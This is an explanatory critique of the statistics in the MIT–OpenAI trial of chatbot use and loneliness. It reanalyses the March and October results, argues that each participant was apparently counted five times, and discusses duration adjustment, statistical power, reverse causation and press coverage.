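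Errors matter most where they affect one condition more than another. A model that rates only the words of a conversation can't detect warmth in tone of voice, so it would understate the empathy of the engaging voice. Written replies may also be longer than spoken ones, which makes each message more likely to contain a sympathetic phrase. Either problem could account for the gap in empathy between text and the engaging voice, which is only about five percentage points. The 14-point gap between the two voices is much harder to explain this way, since both are spoken.

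The model's flags are also less reliable for rare behaviors. If it wrongly flags even 1% of messages as encouraging excessive use, false alarms could account for most of the rates in that row.

Fang and colleagues report the share of messages with a label, while Phang and colleagues mostly report the share of conversations with at least one labelled message, which inflates the figures for long conversations. If 2% of messages are falsely labelled, a conversation of 10 messages has an 18% chance of containing a false label, and one of 50 messages has a 64% chance. Phang and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating how often a label would appear in a fixed number of messages drawn from each conversation. After the correction, heavier users still showed more emotional cues, though the figures for the heaviest users fell somewhat.

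## How the data were analysed and why the results changed

Fang and colleagues compared the conditions with two kinds of statistical model. One used participants' week 4 scores, adjusted for their starting scores, and the other used all of their weekly scores.

### The two models

The main results come from a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors while holding the others fixed. In the March version, the regression for each outcome has this form:

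Week-4 score = a + b₁ (neutral voice) + b₂ (engaging voice) + b₃ (personal) + b₄ (non-personal) + c₁ (baseline) + c₂ (age) + c₃ (gender) + c₄ (daily duration) + error

Each of the four condition terms equals 1 for participants who had that modality or task and 0 for everyone else. All four are 0 for those who typed about topics they chose, so b₁ is the difference between the neutral voice and text, and b₃ is the difference between personal and open-ended conversation. The constant a sets the overall level, and the error is what the other terms don't explain.

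For loneliness, b₁ was −0.04 and b₃ was 0.03. The model therefore predicts that someone who discussed personal matters with the neutral voice will end up 0.01 points less lonely than someone in the text and open-ended condition with the same baseline, age, gender and daily duration.

Most of the predictive power comes from the baseline. Its coefficient for loneliness was 0.88, so people who started one point lonelier than others ended 0.88 points lonelier on average. Controlling for the baseline removes much of the variation unrelated to the chatbot, which makes small differences between conditions easier to detect. The October version keeps this regression but leaves out daily duration.

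The mixed-effects model uses every weekly score:

Score in a given week = a + b (week) + condition terms + adjustments + personal term + error

The personal term is a separate constant for each participant. Some people are consistently lonelier than others, and without this term the model would count five high scores from one lonely person as if they came from five lonely people. In the March version, the coefficient for time is −0.02 for both loneliness and socialization. If that is the change per week, each fell by about 0.08 points over the month.

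### What the two versions report

In the March regressions, engaging-voice users ended the trial 0.114 points less dependent on the chatbot than text users. People assigned the personal task ended 0.032 points lonelier than people assigned the open-ended task, but less dependent on the chatbot. Users of both voices also scored lower on loneliness and problematic use than text users.

Fang and colleagues then let the effect of each condition vary with how long participants chatted each day. Among people who chatted for longer, the neutral voice was associated with less socialization (β = −0.05, p = 0.003) and more problematic use (β = 0.03, p = 0.002) than text. Longer non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence than longer open-ended ones (β = 0.05, p = 0.006), but with a smaller loss of socialization (β = 0.05, p = 0.001).

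Phang and colleagues report the same pattern for voice and topic, but they analyzed the same participants in the same way, so their report isn't independent confirmation. They add that people who began with high dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text.

The mixed-effects table in the March version was also a warning sign, because it showed no significant effect of modality or task on any outcome. The mixed-effects model may simply have been less sensitive, since a condition term in this kind of model averages over all the weeks, including early ones when the chatbot had had little time to make a difference. But the two models also gave different indications of how much evidence the trial contained.

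The October abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but the body of the paper reports lower dependence (β = −0.09, p = 0.05, 95% CI −0.18 to 0.00) and lower problematic use for personal conversations. A supplementary table describes the dependence result as "not significant after correction", which resolves the apparent contradiction for that measure.

A correction for multiple comparisons accounts for the number of tests, which here is 16 (four condition terms for each of four outcomes). If no condition had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 16, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003, so a result at 0.05 does not meet it.

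This explains how the October abstract fits with the October tables, but not why the results changed since March. Several of the March p-values, including 0.0002 for the neutral voice and dependence, were far below 0.003 and would have passed the same correction.

### Counting each person five times

The most likely explanation is that the March regression used five rows of data per person instead of one. Its table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of rows minus the number of coefficients estimated. The regression has nine coefficients, so with one row for each of the 981 people, the figure should be 972. The printed figure instead fits 981 × 5 = 4,905 rows. The March mixed-effects table also has 4,905 rows, which is correct there because each person contributed five weekly scores.

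This suggests that Fang and colleagues ran the week-4 regression on a file with five rows per person. If the five rows were identical, the coefficients would not change, but the software would treat 981 people as 4,905. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each coefficient, would therefore shrink by a factor of about √5, or 2.24.

The standard errors support this. For two groups of about 327 people, the standard error of the difference is roughly the residual standard deviation (the typical size of the error term) times √(2/327). For loneliness, the residual standard deviation is 0.396, which gives a standard error of 0.031. The March table lists 0.014, which is what the formula would give if each group had 5 × 327 = 1,635 people.

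The same calculation for dependence, with 327 people per group, gives a standard error of 0.044. The October version reports the same value for the personal task, so the revised analysis seems to count each person once. All of this is an inference from the printed numbers, but three separate figures support it.

Dividing a coefficient by its standard error gives a t-value, and a t-value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. If the standard errors in the March results were too small by a factor of √5, the t-values were too large by the same factor, and dividing them by √5 corrects them.

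| March result | Coefficient | March p-value | Corrected t | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness: neutral voice vs text | −0.04 | 0.005 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Loneliness: engaging voice vs text | −0.03 | 0.02 | −1.0 | 0.30 |
| Loneliness: personal vs open-ended | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Dependence: neutral voice vs text | −0.07 | 0.0002 | −1.7 | 0.10 |
| Dependence: engaging voice vs text | −0.11 | <0.0001 | −2.6 | 0.01 |
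| Dependence: personal vs open-ended | −0.06 | 0.004 | −1.3 | 0.20 |
| Problematic use: neutral voice vs text | −0.03 | 0.001 | −1.5 | 0.14 |
| Problematic use: engaging voice vs text | −0.04 | 0.0001 | −1.7 | 0.08 |
| Problematic use: personal vs open-ended | −0.03 | 0.0007 | −1.5 | 0.13 |
| Dependence: daily duration | 0.10 | <0.0001 | About 5 | <0.0001 |

Of the nine differences between conditions, only the lower dependence of engaging-voice users is still significant, and it would not be significant after correction for 16 tests. If the models that let effects vary with duration have the same fault, the four results quoted from them are not significant either, because their t-values fall to between 1.2 and 1.5 in absolute value. There would then be little evidence that the benefits of voice fade with heavy use.

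### Why adjusting for duration is risky

The engaging-voice result has another weakness. The March regression adjusts for how long participants used the chatbot each day, which they decided after being assigned to a condition and which the condition itself seems to have changed. Engaging-voice users averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text users.

Suppose an engaging voice makes people more dependent, but only by getting them to chat for longer. A regression that compares people who chatted for the same amount of time would show no effect, because it removes the effect of longer chats. Someone deciding whether to release the product would want to know the total effect, including the part that comes from extra use.

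Adjusting for duration can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. A text user who averages six minutes a day is unusually keen for that group, while an engaging-voice user with the same average is typical. If keen users are more prone to dependence, text users will look more dependent than engaging-voice users at any given duration, even if the two modalities are equally harmless. The duration estimates probably miss more of the time that text users spent, which would make this bias worse.

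The results for the personal task give a rough idea of how much the adjustment matters. The task's coefficient for dependence was about −0.06 with the adjustment in March and −0.087 without it in October. People in the personal task chatted for 0.9 minutes a day less than people in the open-ended task, so a gap of 0.9 minutes went with a shift of about 0.03. Engaging-voice users chatted for 1.8 minutes a day more than text users. At the same rate, removing the adjustment would move their coefficient by about 0.05 in the other direction, from −0.114 to about −0.06. With a standard error of 0.044, the t-value would be about −1.4.

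This calculation assumes that nothing else in the revision affected these coefficients, and the March figure for the personal task is rounded. Still, it suggests that counting each person once and leaving out duration are together enough to make the strongest March result about the conditions insignificant.

### How small a difference the trial could detect

A null result is informative only if the trial could have detected an effect large enough to matter. A true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. For loneliness, that is 2.8 × 0.031, or about 0.09 points on the 1-to-4 scale.

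The smallest detectable difference is about 0.11 standard deviations of the starting scores, and less than the 0.125 points that a score changes when one answer moves by one step. Much of this fairly high sensitivity comes from adjusting for the baseline. Without that adjustment, the standard error would be about 0.06 and the smallest detectable difference about 0.17 points.

The October null result is good evidence against large differences between the modalities or between the tasks, at least among people who finish such a study. It is much weaker evidence against differences the size of those in the March version. If the neutral voice lowered loneliness by 0.04 points compared with text, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The smallest difference the trial could reliably detect was larger for dependence, at about 0.12 points, and was about 0.15 points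 when comparing two single conditions on loneliness.

These figures are for a single test. After a correction for many tests, the differences would have to be larger still.

### Heavier users fared worse in both versions

In the March version, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier (β = 0.03), less social (β = −0.05), more dependent (β = 0.10) and with more problematic use (β = 0.04). The link with dependence remains strong after correcting for counting each person five times. The link with loneliness is weaker, with a corrected t-value of about 2.4 if the coefficient is per standard deviation of duration, as the size of the standard errors suggests. The October version also finds worse outcomes among heavier users.

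However, nobody was assigned to chat for longer, so this part of the study is observational. Adjusting for the baseline accounts for the possibility that people who were already lonely chatted more, but not for events during the month. If two people start with the same score and one goes through a breakup in week 2, that person may become lonelier and also use the chatbot more. The regression would then attribute the extra loneliness to the extra minutes.

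The baseline score is also a noisy measure of loneliness. Two people who both score 2.2 on an eight-item questionnaire may not be equally lonely, and if the lonelier one chats more, some of that initial difference will look like an effect of duration.

Critics of the March version have rightly made reverse causation their main objection to its warnings about heavy use. They add that the effects are small and that a few minutes a day seems unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. One remedy they suggest is to analyze the change in each person's score instead of the final score, but this would not help. The regression already includes the baseline score, so subtracting it from the outcome lowers the baseline's coefficient by 1 and leaves the coefficient for duration unchanged.

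The existing regression accounts for improvement. Someone who starts at 3.5 on loneliness and ends at 2.75 is still lonelier than average, but their final score is lower than the model would have predicted, which is about 3.3. If that person is a heavy user, the result counts against a link between heavy use and loneliness.

Daily duration may also be a marker for ChatGPT use outside the study, since the participants who chatted most on the study account may have used their own accounts heavily too.

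A longer study can separate the two directions somewhat better by checking which change comes first. The 12-month study *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* linked increased social use of chatbots to later emotional isolation. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that in the same study, people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. The study also accounted for major life events such as moving home or a breakup, which addresses part of the problem in the example above.

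If loneliness increases chatbot use and chatbot use also increases loneliness, the correlation in the MIT–OpenAI trial could reflect both effects. But the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness rests on a single survey question, from a study in which only about 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one time. That study's researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They also studied social use over many months, whereas the trial paid participants to do a daily task that might be about inflation or used cars.

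The associations with personal traits need at least as much caution. In the March version, people more prone to emotional attachment tended to be lonelier at the end of the trial, and people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. Trust could lead to dependence, but relying on a chatbot could also lead people to trust it.

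### How the press used the March results

The link with heavy use attracted much of the attention. Fortune (2025) wrote on 24 March, three days after the paper appeared, that "ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier." The article went on to quote the abstract, which reports only that higher use "correlated" with loneliness. Even with the hedge "might," Fortune's sentence presents ChatGPT as the cause.

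In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a press article reproduced on the lab's website, Fang had warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful. The paper was less careful. Fang and colleagues headed their results on duration "Daily AI chatbot usage impacts loneliness and socialization with real people", so the causal language journalists used was already in the paper.
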